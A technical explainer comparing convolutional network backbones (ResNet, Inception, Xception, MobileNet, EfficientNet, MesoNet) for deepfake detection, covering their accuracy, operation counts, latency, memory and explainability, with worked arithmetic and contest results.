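# Choosing a convolutional network for deepfake detection: accuracy, speed, memory and explainability

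## What is a CNN deepfake detector, and how is its cost measured?

A deepfake is a picture or video in which software, usually a neural network, has altered or invented a person's face. A deepfake detector is a program that estimates how likely a picture or video is to be fake. Many detectors are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image classifiers that learn from labelled examples which small visual patterns separate one class from another. Developers usually take a standard network designed to recognise everyday objects in photographs, such as ResNet, Inception, Xception, MobileNet or EfficientNet, and retrain it on real and fake faces. This network, called the detector's backbone, turns an image of a face into a list of numbers called features. A small classifier then turns the features into a probability that the face is fake.

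The choice of backbone largely determines how much arithmetic a detector needs and how big its file is. It has less effect on accuracy, which also depends on the training data, and on speed, which also depends on the hardware and the rest of the program.

There are several kinds of deepfake. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head. Reenactment keeps the person but changes their expression or mouth to match someone else's performance or a soundtrack. A wholly generated face belongs to no real person, because a generative model produces the entire picture. Older face swaps blend a synthetic patch into the original frame, which can leave a seam for a detector to find. Yan, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *DF40* that newer swapping methods such as SimSwap also generate the background, so they leave no seam.

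### From video file to verdict

*DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning entry of a detection contest, and its design is typical. Given a ten-second clip of 300 frames, the program decodes the file and uses only 15 frames, picked at equal intervals. A separate network finds the face in each of these frames. The program enlarges the box around the face by a factor of 1.2, cuts that region out and resizes it to 224×224 pixels. The classifier receives only this region, called the face crop. Many detectors also align the crop, rotating it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.

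The crop then goes through the backbone. The winning team used three versions of EfficientNet and combined their outputs into one probability per face. Averaging these probabilities over the 15 frames gives a score for the video. The contest required only this score, but acting on it also requires a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the program flags the video as fake.

Averaging can hide frames that look strongly fake. If five of the 15 crops score 0.9 and ten score 0.2, the mean is 0.43 and the video passes. *Towards Benchmarking and Evaluating Deepfake Detection* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists voting among the frames as the other common rule, which would also pass this video.

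Cropping frames to the face can greatly improve a detector's accuracy. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) trained Xception once on whole frames and once on face crops, and tested both versions on real frames and four types of fake. On lightly compressed video, cropping raised accuracy from 74.8% to 95.7%. That 21-point gain is larger than the 12.6-point gap on the same test between Xception and MesoNet, a far smaller network that also received crops and scored 83.1%. When two detectors prepare their inputs differently, a difference in their scores may therefore have little to do with their backbones.

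### What a convolution layer computes

A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. Here is a strip of a greyscale image with a vertical edge in it, dark on the left and brighter on the right, and a 3×3 filter:

```
image strip           filter         output
10 10 10 50 50       -1  0  1
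10 10 10 50 50       -1  0  1       0  120  120
10 10 10 50 50       -1  0  1
```

At the leftmost position, the filter covers only 10s, and the sum is 3 × (−10 + 0 + 10) = 0. One step to the right, its last column covers the 50s, and the sum is 3 × (−10 + 0 + 50) = 120. The last position also gives 120. This filter gives zero on flat areas and a large number at a vertical edge, such as the border where a swapped face meets the original cheek. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the labels.

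A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so a filter has one 3×3 grid for each channel and adds all the products into a single number. A layer has many filters, often hundreds, and the output of each becomes one channel of the next layer's input. Some backbones reduce the arithmetic by splitting this operation into two steps, which is called a depthwise separable convolution. After the last layer, the network typically averages each channel into one feature. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, *z*, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), so *z* = 0 gives 0.5 and *z* = 2 gives 0.88.

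Rössler and colleagues turned Xception into a detector by replacing its last layer with one that has two outputs, real and fake. They kept the other weights, which the network had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained the new layer alone for three passes over the data, then continued training for 15 more and kept the version that did best on separate validation videos.

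### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a detector gives three fake videos the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three fakes and wrongly flags one of the three real videos. The share of real items that a detector flags is its false-positive rate, here 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would remove the false positive, while lowering it to 0.3 would catch every fake but still flag one real video.

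The AUC, or "area under the curve", is a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real item. In the example, eight of the nine possible pairs of a fake and a real video are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUC does not guarantee good performance at a particular threshold. If all six scores were halved, the AUC would still be 0.89, but the detector would catch no fakes at a threshold of 0.5.

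Accuracy depends on the proportion of fakes in the test set. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset built at Facebook in which 104,500 of the 128,154 videos are fake. A program that labeled every video fake would be right on 82% of them. On most platforms, however, fakes are the minority. If 10 of 1,000 uploads are fake, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate wrongly flags about 50 real ones, five times the number of fakes.

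False-positive rates can be much higher than that. Rössler and colleagues also ran a public benchmark of 1,000 images, which they had resized and compressed in ways unknown to the contestants. Their Xception detector recognised 96% of the images from one face-swapping method, but it also flagged 48% of the real images as fake. Face-tracking failures may have caused some of those errors, because the program labelled an image fake whenever the face tracker failed.

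Four datasets recur in comparisons of backbones:

- FaceForensics++, by Rössler and colleagues, has 1,000 real YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes from two face-swapping and two reenactment methods, each at three levels of compression.
- Celeb-DF, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Celeb-DF*, has 590 real videos of 59 celebrities and 5,639 face swaps with fewer visible flaws than earlier datasets had.
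- DFDC, by Dolhansky and colleagues, has more than 100,000 clips from footage of 3,426 paid actors, with eight manipulation methods.
- DF40, by Yan and colleagues, has fakes from 40 methods, covering swaps, reenactment, wholly generated faces and edits of attributes such as age.

These datasets are not independent, since DF40 takes most of its real footage from FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) extends Celeb-DF from one forgery method to 22. In all four datasets, researchers made the fakes themselves. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) instead collected fakes that had circulated in 2024, and found that the accuracy of leading detectors dropped sharply on them.

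In the easiest kind of test, the training and test videos are different but come from the same dataset, so the detector has already learned from the same forgery methods. A cross-dataset test uses fakes from a dataset or generator that played no part in training. Yan and colleagues show how much depends on this. They trained Xception on face swaps that they had made from FaceForensics++ footage:

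| Test fakes | AUC, FaceForensics++ footage | AUC, Celeb-DF footage |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps | 0.991 | 0.922 |
| Reenactment | 0.892 | 0.657 |
| Wholly generated faces | 0.810 | 0.642 |

The swapping methods were the same in both columns, so the drop from 0.991 to 0.922 comes from the change of footage alone. A new type of fake lowers the score more, and the two changes together bring it much closer to chance. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing which fakes the detector was trained on.

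### Measuring cost

Parameters are the learned weights of a network, and they set the size of its file. Xception has about 20.8 million, which at four bytes each take up 83 megabytes. Multiply-adds count the arithmetic for one image: one multiplication plus one addition for each weight at each position. For a convolution layer with K×K filters, C_in input channels, C_out output channels and an output H pixels high and W wide, leaving aside small extra terms:

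- parameters = K² × C_in × C_out
- multiply-adds = K² × C_in × C_out × H × W

A layer with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 56×56 output has 36,864 parameters and needs about 116 million multiply-adds. Doubling the height and width of the image quadruples the multiply-adds but doesn't change the number of parameters, so a model with a small file can still need a lot of computation.

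Many papers report "FLOPs" (floating-point operations), a term with two meanings. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines FLOPs as the number of multiply-adds. Other authors count the multiplication and the addition separately, which gives about twice the number, so a twofold difference between two papers may come only from the counting method. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, found both conventions in one study, whose formula included a factor of 2 that its accompanying code left out. Lin and colleagues report 8.24 billion FLOPs for a detector built on ResNet-50. The usual figure for that network is about 4 billion multiply-adds, so they appear to use the doubled count.

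Latency is the time from an input to its result, and throughput is the number of images that the system processes per second. Graphics processors (GPUs) work on many images at once, so throughput is not simply the inverse of latency. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) give the example of a batch of 100 items that takes one second, where throughput is 100 items per second but latency is one second. A service that scans a backlog of uploads needs high throughput, while a detector that has to warn someone during a video call needs low latency.

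Peak memory is the most memory the network uses at any one time while running. It includes the weights and the activations, which are the network's intermediate results. In the example layer, the weights take about 0.15 megabytes at four bytes per number, and the output takes 0.8 megabytes. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will fit in a phone's memory while running. Peak memory also varies with hardware and software, since one program may free or reuse memory that another keeps occupied.

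Lin and colleagues timed a range of detectors on one model of graphics card, an NVIDIA 2080 Ti. Four of them show how badly one measure predicts another:

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 20.81 | 16.84 | 5.25 |
| Multiple-attention, on EfficientNet-B4 | 18.83 | 6.80 | 25.48 |
| MesoNet-4 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 5.11 |
| Patch detector, on the early part of ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 2.10 | 0.73 |

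The number of operations these detectors need does not predict how long they take to run. MesoNet-4 needs 140 times fewer operations than Xception but takes almost the same time. The EfficientNet-B4 detector needs fewer than half of Xception's operations but takes almost five times as long. The patch detector performs more than 17 times as many operations as MesoNet-4 but runs in a seventh of the time.

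Dehghani and colleagues explain why such reversals happen. An operation count leaves out which steps must wait for earlier ones and how often the processor fetches numbers from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Barba Roque and Cruz saw the effect in single convolution layers on a much newer card, an RTX 4090. When they enlarged the filter and shrank the image to keep the operation count the same, the running time generally rose, because the card spreads work over image positions more easily than over filter positions. Even trivial changes affected speed. In one experiment, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17 to 20% faster than the rest. Measured time is the better guide for anyone who has to run the detector, but it applies only to the hardware and software tested.

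A reported time per image usually covers only the network, not the earlier steps of decoding the video and finding the face. The contest that Jiang and colleagues describe instead timed complete entries on a server with one V100 graphics card. The winner took 7,690 seconds for 3,000 videos, or about 2.6 seconds per video, and the organisers credited its speed partly to a faster face detector.

### Explaining a decision

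A detector outputs a score, such as 0.93, but no reason for it. Explaining the detector's decision means identifying what in the face crop produced that score, for example the texture around the mouth or a change of colour along the jaw. The explanation is often a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the face. The map's usefulness depends on its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the network used.

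A heatmap can correctly locate a forgery and still misrepresent what the detector relied on. Rössler and colleagues supply masks that mark every altered pixel in their fakes, but even when a heatmap matches the mask, the network may have relied on compression traces elsewhere in the crop. An explanation of the network also leaves out the rest of the program. If the face tracker fails and the software outputs "fake" by default, a heatmap of the backbone can't explain that result.

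## How do the main architectures differ?

The standard backbones all stack convolution layers, but they differ in how the layers connect and how each layer divides up its arithmetic. Their designers worked with ImageNet photographs rather than deepfakes, and judged each network mainly by its top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its first choice among 1,000 classes is right.

### ResNet

Extra layers let a network build more complex patterns out of simple ones, but plain stacks of layers became less accurate beyond a certain depth. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The 34-layer network had the higher error, 28.5% against 27.9%. It also did worse on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. In principle, it could have matched the smaller network by copying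 its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

ResNet makes it easy to find. A shortcut connection carries the input of a small block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. The shortcut has no weights and adds almost no arithmetic. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's error stayed at 27.9%.

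Inside each block, a step called ReLU follows most convolutions and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a step like this, several convolutions in a row would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing. But ReLU also discards information, and the later designs differ in where they use it.

ResNet-18 has blocks of two 3×3 convolutions. ResNet-50 has three-layer "bottleneck" blocks, which apply a 3×3 convolution to a reduced number of channels so that the network can carry many channels between blocks with fewer weights. The first and last layers of each block are 1×1 convolutions, which mix the channels at each position without combining neighbouring positions. In the first stage of the network, a typical block reduces 256 channels to 64, applies the 3×3 convolution, and expands the result to 256 again. These three layers have 69,632 weights in total,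 while two 3×3 convolutions on all 256 channels would need about 1.18 million, about 17 times as many.

### Inception

The Inception module predates ResNet. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced it in GoogLeNet, a network with one-twelfth the parameters of the 2012 ImageNet winner and much better accuracy. The module applies convolutions of different sizes to the same input in parallel and stacks their outputs as channels of the next layer's input. Most branches start with a 1×1 convolution that cuts the number of channels, for the same reason as in ResNet's bottleneck.

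A filter's weights and computation grow with the square of its width, so Inception-v3, the version of Inception common in deepfake detection, replaces large filters with sequences of small ones (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*). Two 3×3 convolutions in a row cover the same area as one 5×5 convolution, but they have 9 + 9 = 18 weights per pair of channels instead of 25, which is 28% fewer. A 1×7 filter followed by a 7×1 filter covers a 7×7 area with 14 weights instead of 49. This second method worked badly in early layers, so Inception-v3 uses it only in the middle of the network, where the image has shrunk to a grid of 17×17 positions.

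Splitting a filter this way also allows an extra ReLU between the two halves. In one control experiment, a network with that ReLU reached 77.2% accuracy, compared with 76.2% without it.

### Xception and the separable convolution

An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and mixes channels in a single step. An Inception module partly separates these operations, since its 1×1 convolutions mix channels first and its larger filters then work on three or four groups of channels. In *Xception* (short for "extreme Inception"), Chollet (2016) separated them fully by giving each channel its own group. The result is nearly the same as the depthwise separable convolution, which other researchers had already used. This convolution first applies one K×K filter to each channel (the depthwise convolution), then mixes the channels with a 1×1 filter (the pointwise convolution).

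The saving follows from counting multiply-adds. A standard convolution needs one for each weight at each output position, which gave the formula in the previous section:

standard cost = H·W·K²·C_in·C_out

In the depthwise step, each output number depends on one channel only and needs K² multiply-adds. There are H·W·C_in such numbers. In the pointwise step, each of the H·W·C_out output numbers needs C_in multiply-adds. Together:

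separable cost = H·W·(K²·C_in + C_in·C_out)

For a 28×28 map with 256 channels in and out and 3×3 filters:

```
standard    28 × 28 × 9 × 256 × 256  =  462,422,016

depthwise   28 × 28 × 9 × 256        =    1,806,336
pointwise   28 × 28 × 256 × 256      =   51,380,224
separable   (sum of the two)         =   53,186,560
```

The separable layer needs 8.7 times fewer multiply-adds than the standard layer. In general, the ratio of separable to standard multiply-adds is 1/C_out + 1/K². With 3×3 filters, the reduction approaches but never reaches a factor of nine as the number of output channels grows. The pointwise step accounts for 97% of the separable layer's multiply-adds in this example.

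In exchange, the separable layer can represent fewer functions. The standard layer in the example has a separate 3×3 pattern for every pair of input and output channels, 65,536 in all. The separable layer has only 256 patterns, one per input channel, and every output channel combines these same patterns using its own weights.

Xception is nevertheless a large network. It has 36 convolution layers, arranged in 14 modules with ResNet-style shortcuts around all but the first and last, and 22.9 million parameters, close to Inception-v3's 23.6 million. It scored 79.0% on ImageNet against 78.2% for Inception-v3, and had a larger lead on a Google dataset of 350 million images. Because the two networks are similar in size, Chollet credits the gain to a better use of parameters. But Xception also does more computation. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, list 8.4 billion operations for Xception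 and 5.7 billion for Inception-v3. On the other hand, Chollet trained both networks with a learning schedule tuned for Inception-v3, which may have held Xception back.

Chollet also tried a ReLU between the depthwise and pointwise steps, but it made the results worse. Szegedy and colleagues had found the opposite for their split filters. Chollet suggests that the ReLU may hurt here because the depthwise step works on one channel at a time, so whatever ReLU deletes is lost.

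### MobileNet

Google's MobileNet family uses separable convolutions to make networks small enough for phones. In *MobileNetV2*, Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018) raise the same concern about ReLU, which can lose information by setting negative values to zero. Suppose a layer has two channels, with values (−3, 2) at one position and (−5, 2) at another. After ReLU, both positions hold (0, 2), and no later layer can tell them apart. If the layer had many channels, the difference would probably survive in some of the others. To illustrate this, they mapped a flat spiral into spaces with different numbers of dimensions, applied ReLU and mapped it back. When the space had only two or three dimensions, separate parts of the spiral collapsed onto one another.

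They concluded that a network can pass its features along in few channels, but should apply ReLU only where there are many. MobileNetV2's building block, the inverted residual, does this in three steps:

1. A 1×1 convolution expands the input to six times as many channels, followed by ReLU6, a version of ReLU that also caps values at 6.
2. A 3×3 depthwise convolution filters each of these channels, again followed by ReLU6.
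3. A 1×1 convolution reduces the channels again, with no ReLU after it.

A ResNet bottleneck is wide at its ends and narrow in the middle because its 3×3 convolution takes a lot of computation. MobileNetV2 uses a depthwise convolution, which takes less, so its block can be wide in the middle and narrow at the ends. A shortcut connects the two ends when the input and output have the same shape. MobileNetV2 omits the ReLU after the block's third step, and restoring it lowered accuracy by several percent.

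For a block with expansion factor t, C_in input channels and C_out output channels, the cost is

H·W·t·C_in·(C_in + K² + C_out)

With 64 channels in and out, a 14×14 map and t = 6, this comes to 10.3 million multiply-adds. An ordinary 3×3 convolution on 64 channels would need 7.2 million, so the block uses about 1.4 times as many but filters 384 channels. The narrow ends also reduce the memory the network needs while running.

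The standard MobileNetV2 needs 300 million multiply-adds. A developer can lower that number by using a smaller input size or a "width multiplier" below 1, which reduces the number of channels in every layer except the last convolution.

Sandler and colleagues designed their block by hand. For the next version, described in *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), a program chose much of the layout by trying out many candidate networks and scoring each on accuracy and on latency on a phone. The score was

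accuracy × (latency / target latency)^w

The exponent w sets how much more accurate a slower network must be to get the same score. With w = −0.07, which an earlier search had used, a network that takes twice as long must be about 5% more accurate in relative terms. *Searching for MobileNetV3* used w = −0.15 for the smaller of its two networks, which raises the requirement to about 11%.

A second program, NetAdapt, then trimmed individual layers. At each step it generated variants that each cut latency by at least 1% of the starting network's latency, trained them briefly, and kept the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and time saved. It repeated this until the network met its target. The team then trained the final design from scratch.

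The team made further changes by hand, and two of them saved a lot of computation by altering only a few layers. MobileNetV2 ends with a 1×1 convolution that produces 1,280 channels at each of 49 positions, and then averages over the positions. MobileNetV3 averages first, so it computes the final features once instead of 49 times. This change also made some neighbouring layers unnecessary, and saved 30 million multiply-adds with almost no loss of accuracy. Reducing the first layer from 32 filters to 16 saved another 10 million.

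MobileNetV3 also contains squeeze-and-excitation modules, which average each channel over the whole image, use the averages to compute a factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiply each channel by its factor. Its later layers replace ReLU with h-swish, x · ReLU6(x + 3)/6, which lets small negative values through and takes little computation on a phone.

A design tuned to one processor may suit another badly. Qin, Leichner and colleagues (2024), in *MobileNetV4*, therefore looked for designs that work well on many kinds of chip. They used a simple estimate, the roofline model, in which the time for a layer is the larger of two numbers:

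- its multiply-adds divided by the processor's peak rate of multiply-adds
- the bytes of weights and activations that it moves, divided by the memory's peak transfer rate

In the 28×28 example, counting each input, output and weight once, the standard convolution performs about 470 multiply-adds for every number it moves, the pointwise convolution 110, and the depthwise convolution fewer than 5. A chip with very fast arithmetic will therefore spend most of the depthwise step waiting for memory. As Qin and colleagues point out, judging a network by its multiply-adds alone means assuming that memory is infinitely fast.

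MobileNetV4 makes heavy use of ordinary convolutions at the start of the network, which are slow only on chips with weak arithmetic, and large fully connected layers at the end, which are slow only where memory is the limit, so no chip is fully slowed by both. The layers in between use a flexible version of the inverted residual with two optional depthwise convolutions, one before the expansion and one after it. A search program first set the number of channels in each layer, then selected which depthwise convolutions to keep and whether each should be 3×3 or 5×5. Qin and colleagues favoured simple, widely supported operations because they had found that squeeze-and-excitation runs slowly on AI accelerator chips. The smallest version, MobileNetV4-Conv-S, has 3.8 million parameters and needs about 200 million multiply-adds. Some larger versions add attention, the central operation of transformers.

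### EfficientNet

With more computing power, designers can enlarge a network by adding layers (depth), adding channels to each layer (width) or using larger input images (resolution). They had usually picked one. Tan and Le found that increasing any one alone brings diminishing returns, and that increasing them together works better. For instance, a larger image needs more layers before a feature can depend on the same part of the face, and more channels to capture the finer detail.

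Their rule ties all three to one number, φ:

- depth: d = α^φ
- width: w = β^φ
- resolution: r = γ^φ
- subject to α·β²·γ² ≈ 2

The squares come from the cost formula. Doubling the number of layers doubles the cost. Doubling the width doubles both C_in and C_out, and doubling the resolution doubles both H and W, so each quadruples the cost. Under the constraint, raising φ by one roughly doubles the multiply-adds.

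Tan and Le searched for the best constants on a small network and found α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. One step therefore adds 20% more layers, 10% more channels and 15% more pixels along each side, and multiplies the computation by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.92. Seven steps would multiply it by 96, and the largest network in the original series, EfficientNet-B7, uses about 95 times as many multiply-adds as the smallest, B0.

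To test the rule itself, they enlarged B0 to about 1.8 billion multiply-adds. Increasing depth, width or resolution alone gave an accuracy of 78.9 to 79.1%, while increasing all three together gave 81.1%.

EfficientNet-B0 consists mainly of MobileNetV2's inverted residual blocks with squeeze-and-excitation added. Its layout came from an automated search that used almost the same score as the search for MobileNetV3, but counted multiply-adds instead of measuring latency because Tan and Le were not targeting a particular device. The EfficientNet series therefore needs very few operations for its accuracy, but the search did not penalise operations that are slow for reasons other than their number of multiply-adds. That fits the timings in the previous section, where a detector built on EfficientNet-B4 was much slower than Xception despite needing fewer operations.

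The later EfficientNetV2 series partly addresses this. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024), which uses it as a detector, attributes its faster training and better efficiency to "fused" blocks. A fused block replaces the 1×1 expansion and depthwise convolutions with one ordinary convolution, which does more arithmetic for each number it moves to or from memory.

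EfficientNet's advantage on ImageNet comes partly from how it was trained. Tan and Le report 83.0% accuracy for B4 against 76.3% for ResNet-50, at a similar number of operations, and acknowledge that better training settings contributed. *Models and pre-trained weights*, from the PyTorch software library, lists two sets of weights for the same ResNet-50, one with 76.1% accuracy and a newer one with 80.9%. The library's B4 scores 83.4%, so a better training recipe closes about two thirds of the gap without any change to the network.

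### MesoNet

Researchers who build detectors often choose a backbone for its performance on ImageNet. *Deepfake Detection*, a comparative study from 2023, selected its models by ImageNet accuracy and number of parameters, and in some cases by earlier results on deepfakes. Afchar, Nozick and colleagues (2018), by contrast, designed MesoNet specifically to find manipulated faces. They reasoned that video compression destroys the fine noise that traditional image forensics relies on, while the overall appearance of a fake face is too convincing to give it away. They therefore used a network with few layers to analyse the level in between, which they called "mesoscopic".

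Meso-4 came from simplifying more complex networks as long as the results did not get worse. It has four convolution layers, each followed by a step that shrinks the image, and a small classifier with one hidden layer. It takes 256×256 face crops and has 27,977 parameters, fewer than a single 3×3 convolution with 64 channels in and out. A variant, MesoInception-4, replaces the first two layers with Inception-style modules and has 28,615 parameters.

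### Sizes and operation counts

The table describes each network in its standard ImageNet form. The parameter counts and multiply-adds come from PyTorch's list, except those for Xception, which come from Hugging Face's *timm documentation*. PyTorch labels its column "GFLOPS", but the values match the multiply-adds in the original papers.

| Network | Native input (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) |
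|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 224×224 | 11.7 | 1.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 224×224 | 25.6 | 4.09 |
| Inception-v3 | 299×299 | 27.2 | 5.71 |
| Xception | 299×299 | 22.9 | 8.40 |
| MobileNetV2 | 224×224 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 224×224 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 224×224 | 5.5 | 0.22 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 224×224 | 5.3 | 0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 380×380 | 19.3 | 4.39 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 600×600 | 66.3 | 37.75 |

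Tan and Le's paper doesn't give input sizes for B4 and B7. Their released code uses 380 and 600 pixels, close to the 392 and 596 that the scaling rule gives for φ = 4 and φ = 7.

Some of these figures differ from those in the original papers, usually because the networks differ slightly. Chollet's count of 23.6 million parameters for Inception-v3 leaves out an auxiliary classifier, a side branch used only during training, which probably explains why PyTorch's number is higher. Kaiming He and colleagues give 3.8 billion multiply-adds for ResNet-50 instead of 4.09 billion. A model list on GitHub distinguishes two versions of the bottleneck block. One halves the image size in the first convolution and the other in the second. Halving it in the second means that three 1×1 convolutions run on larger maps. By the formula for multiply-adds, this adds 0.23 billion, which is most of the difference.

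A detector has fewer parameters than the table lists, because it doesn't need to classify 1,000 kinds of object. Xception's last layer connects 2,048 features to 1,000 classes, which takes about 2.05 million parameters. Replacing it with a two-output layer leaves 20.8 million, the figure in the previous section. The reduction is proportionally larger for small networks. MobileNetV2's last layer has 1.28 million of its 3.5 million parameters, so a detector built on it has only about 2.2 million. The number of multiply-adds hardly changes, because the last layer runs once per image rather than at every position.

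### The effect of input size

The native input size is the one at which the designers trained or tested the network, but these backbones also work with other sizes because they average each channel over all positions before the classifier. For example, Xception in the Keras software library defaults to 299×299 pixels but accepts images as small as 71×71 once the developer removes the original classifier.

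Computation grows with the square of the image's side, because both formulas for it multiply by H and W. In Tan and Le's measurements, doubling the side of ResNet-50's input quadrupled its multiply-adds, from 4.1 to 16.4 billion. In general the relationship is only approximate, because map sizes round to whole numbers and the computation in a few layers doesn't depend on image size.

Applying this rule to the figures above gives the approximate cost, in billions of multiply-adds, of four backbones at four common crop sizes:

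| Backbone | 224 px | 256 px | 299 px | 380 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| Xception | 4.7 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 |

On the same crop, Xception needs only about 15% more operations than ResNet-50. At their native input sizes it needs about twice as many, mostly because its input image is larger. EfficientNet-B4 needs just over a third as many operations as ResNet-50 on the same crop, but about the same number at their native input sizes.

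Differences in input size and counting method also explain why papers on deepfake detection report FLOP counts for Xception that differ by more than a factor of three. The benchmark by Lin and colleagues in the previous section lists 16.84 billion, which is twice 8.4 billion, so it fits a 299-pixel input with multiplications and additions counted separately. *MC-LCR* (2021) ran all its networks at 256 pixels and lists 11.9 billion, close to double the 6.2 billion in the table, so it also fits separate counting. *D2Fusion* (2025) lists 4.61 billion, which would fit a 224-pixel input with each multiply-add counted once.

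*D2Fusion* lists 39.7 million parameters for Xception, which is harder to reconcile with Chollet's 22.9 million. A larger network also called Xception has 39.9 million, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for xception65.tf_in1k*, but it needs 14.0 billion multiply-adds at 299 pixels, which doesn't match the 4.61 billion. The parameter counts for Meso-4 also differ, with Lin and colleagues listing 0.28 million, ten times the number that Afchar and colleagues report.

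A smaller input image can lower accuracy both because it contains less detail and because the network does less computation on it. Szegedy and colleagues separated these effects by adjusting the early layers of an Inception network to keep total computation the same at every input size. Accuracy on ImageNet was 76.6% at 299 pixels, 76.4% at 151 and 75.2% at 79. For photographs of objects, much of the benefit usually credited to larger images therefore came from the extra computation. Detail may matter more for deepfake detection, since the traces of a forgery can be finer than the features that distinguish a dog from a car. But if a face is 120 pixels wide in the original video, enlarging it to 380 pixels multiplies the computation by ten without adding any detail.

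## How much does the architecture affect accuracy?

In published comparisons, Xception or EfficientNet is often much more accurate than ResNet and smaller networks. When researchers train the detectors on the same data, most of these gaps shrink, and the ranking changes from one dataset to the next. Two effects of design are more consistent: very small networks are less accurate than larger ones on compressed video, and networks that shrink the image in their first layer miss fine traces that reveal wholly generated images.

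### How Xception and EfficientNet became the standard choices

Xception became the usual backbone after the FaceForensics++ comparison of 2019. Rössler and colleagues trained six detectors on face crops from all four of their forgery methods and tested them at three levels of compression. Four of the six scored as follows (accuracy in %):

| Detector | Uncompressed | Lightly compressed | Heavily compressed |
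|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.3 | 95.7 | 81.0 |
| MesoNet (MesoInception-4) | 95.2 | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| Small forensic network | 98.7 | 83.0 | 66.8 |
| Hand-designed features | 97.6 | 71.0 | 56.0 |

The forensic network's first layer suppresses the content of the picture. The hand-designed method counts small pixel patterns and passes the counts to a simple classifier.

Without compression, all six detectors scored above 95%, so the choice of network hardly mattered. Compression removes fine traces, and the small networks and hand-designed features lost the most accuracy. Xception's lead over MesoNet grew from four points without compression to more than ten at both levels of compression. People did worse than either network. At heavy compression, 204 volunteers who saw images for a few seconds were right 58.7% of the time.

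Rössler and colleagues attribute Xception's lead to its size and its earlier training on ImageNet. Their experiment can't separate these two effects, and the input sizes also differed, with the forensic network receiving 128×128 crops and MesoNet 256×256. The result favours a large pretrained network over small specialised ones, but it doesn't show whether ResNet-50 would have done as well as Xception, because they tested no ResNet, Inception or other large pretrained network.

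On their public benchmark, Xception's lead over MesoNet shrank to four points, with 70.1% accuracy against 66.0%. Xception caught more fakes of every type, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of real images, compared with MesoNet's 27%. Part of the difference between them may therefore come from how readily each one labels an image fake.

EfficientNet gained its reputation in 2020, when a detector built on it won the DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC). Dolhansky and colleagues report that 2,114 teams took part. The organisers ranked them on 10,000 hidden clips, half of them fake. Half of the clips came from the internet, and the rest were new DFDC footage. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* reports that the winner, Selim Seferbekov, used five EfficientNet-B7 networks together.

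The contest scored entries by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a program that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. The top five entries were very close:

| Place | Networks | All hidden clips | DFDC clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EfficientNet-B7 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| 2 | Xception | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
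| 3 | Several EfficientNets | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| 4 | EfficientNet, Xception, ResNet and a video network | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| 5 | Seven networks, three of them for video | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

In the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), the winning EfficientNet-B7 entry had a log loss only 0.0005 lower than the Xception entry. Converted to probabilities with e^−loss, the two scores are 65.19% and 65.16% for the correct answer. On the DFDC clips alone, the Xception entry did better than the winner. At native input sizes, one EfficientNet-B7 needs about 4.5 times as many multiply-adds as one Xception.

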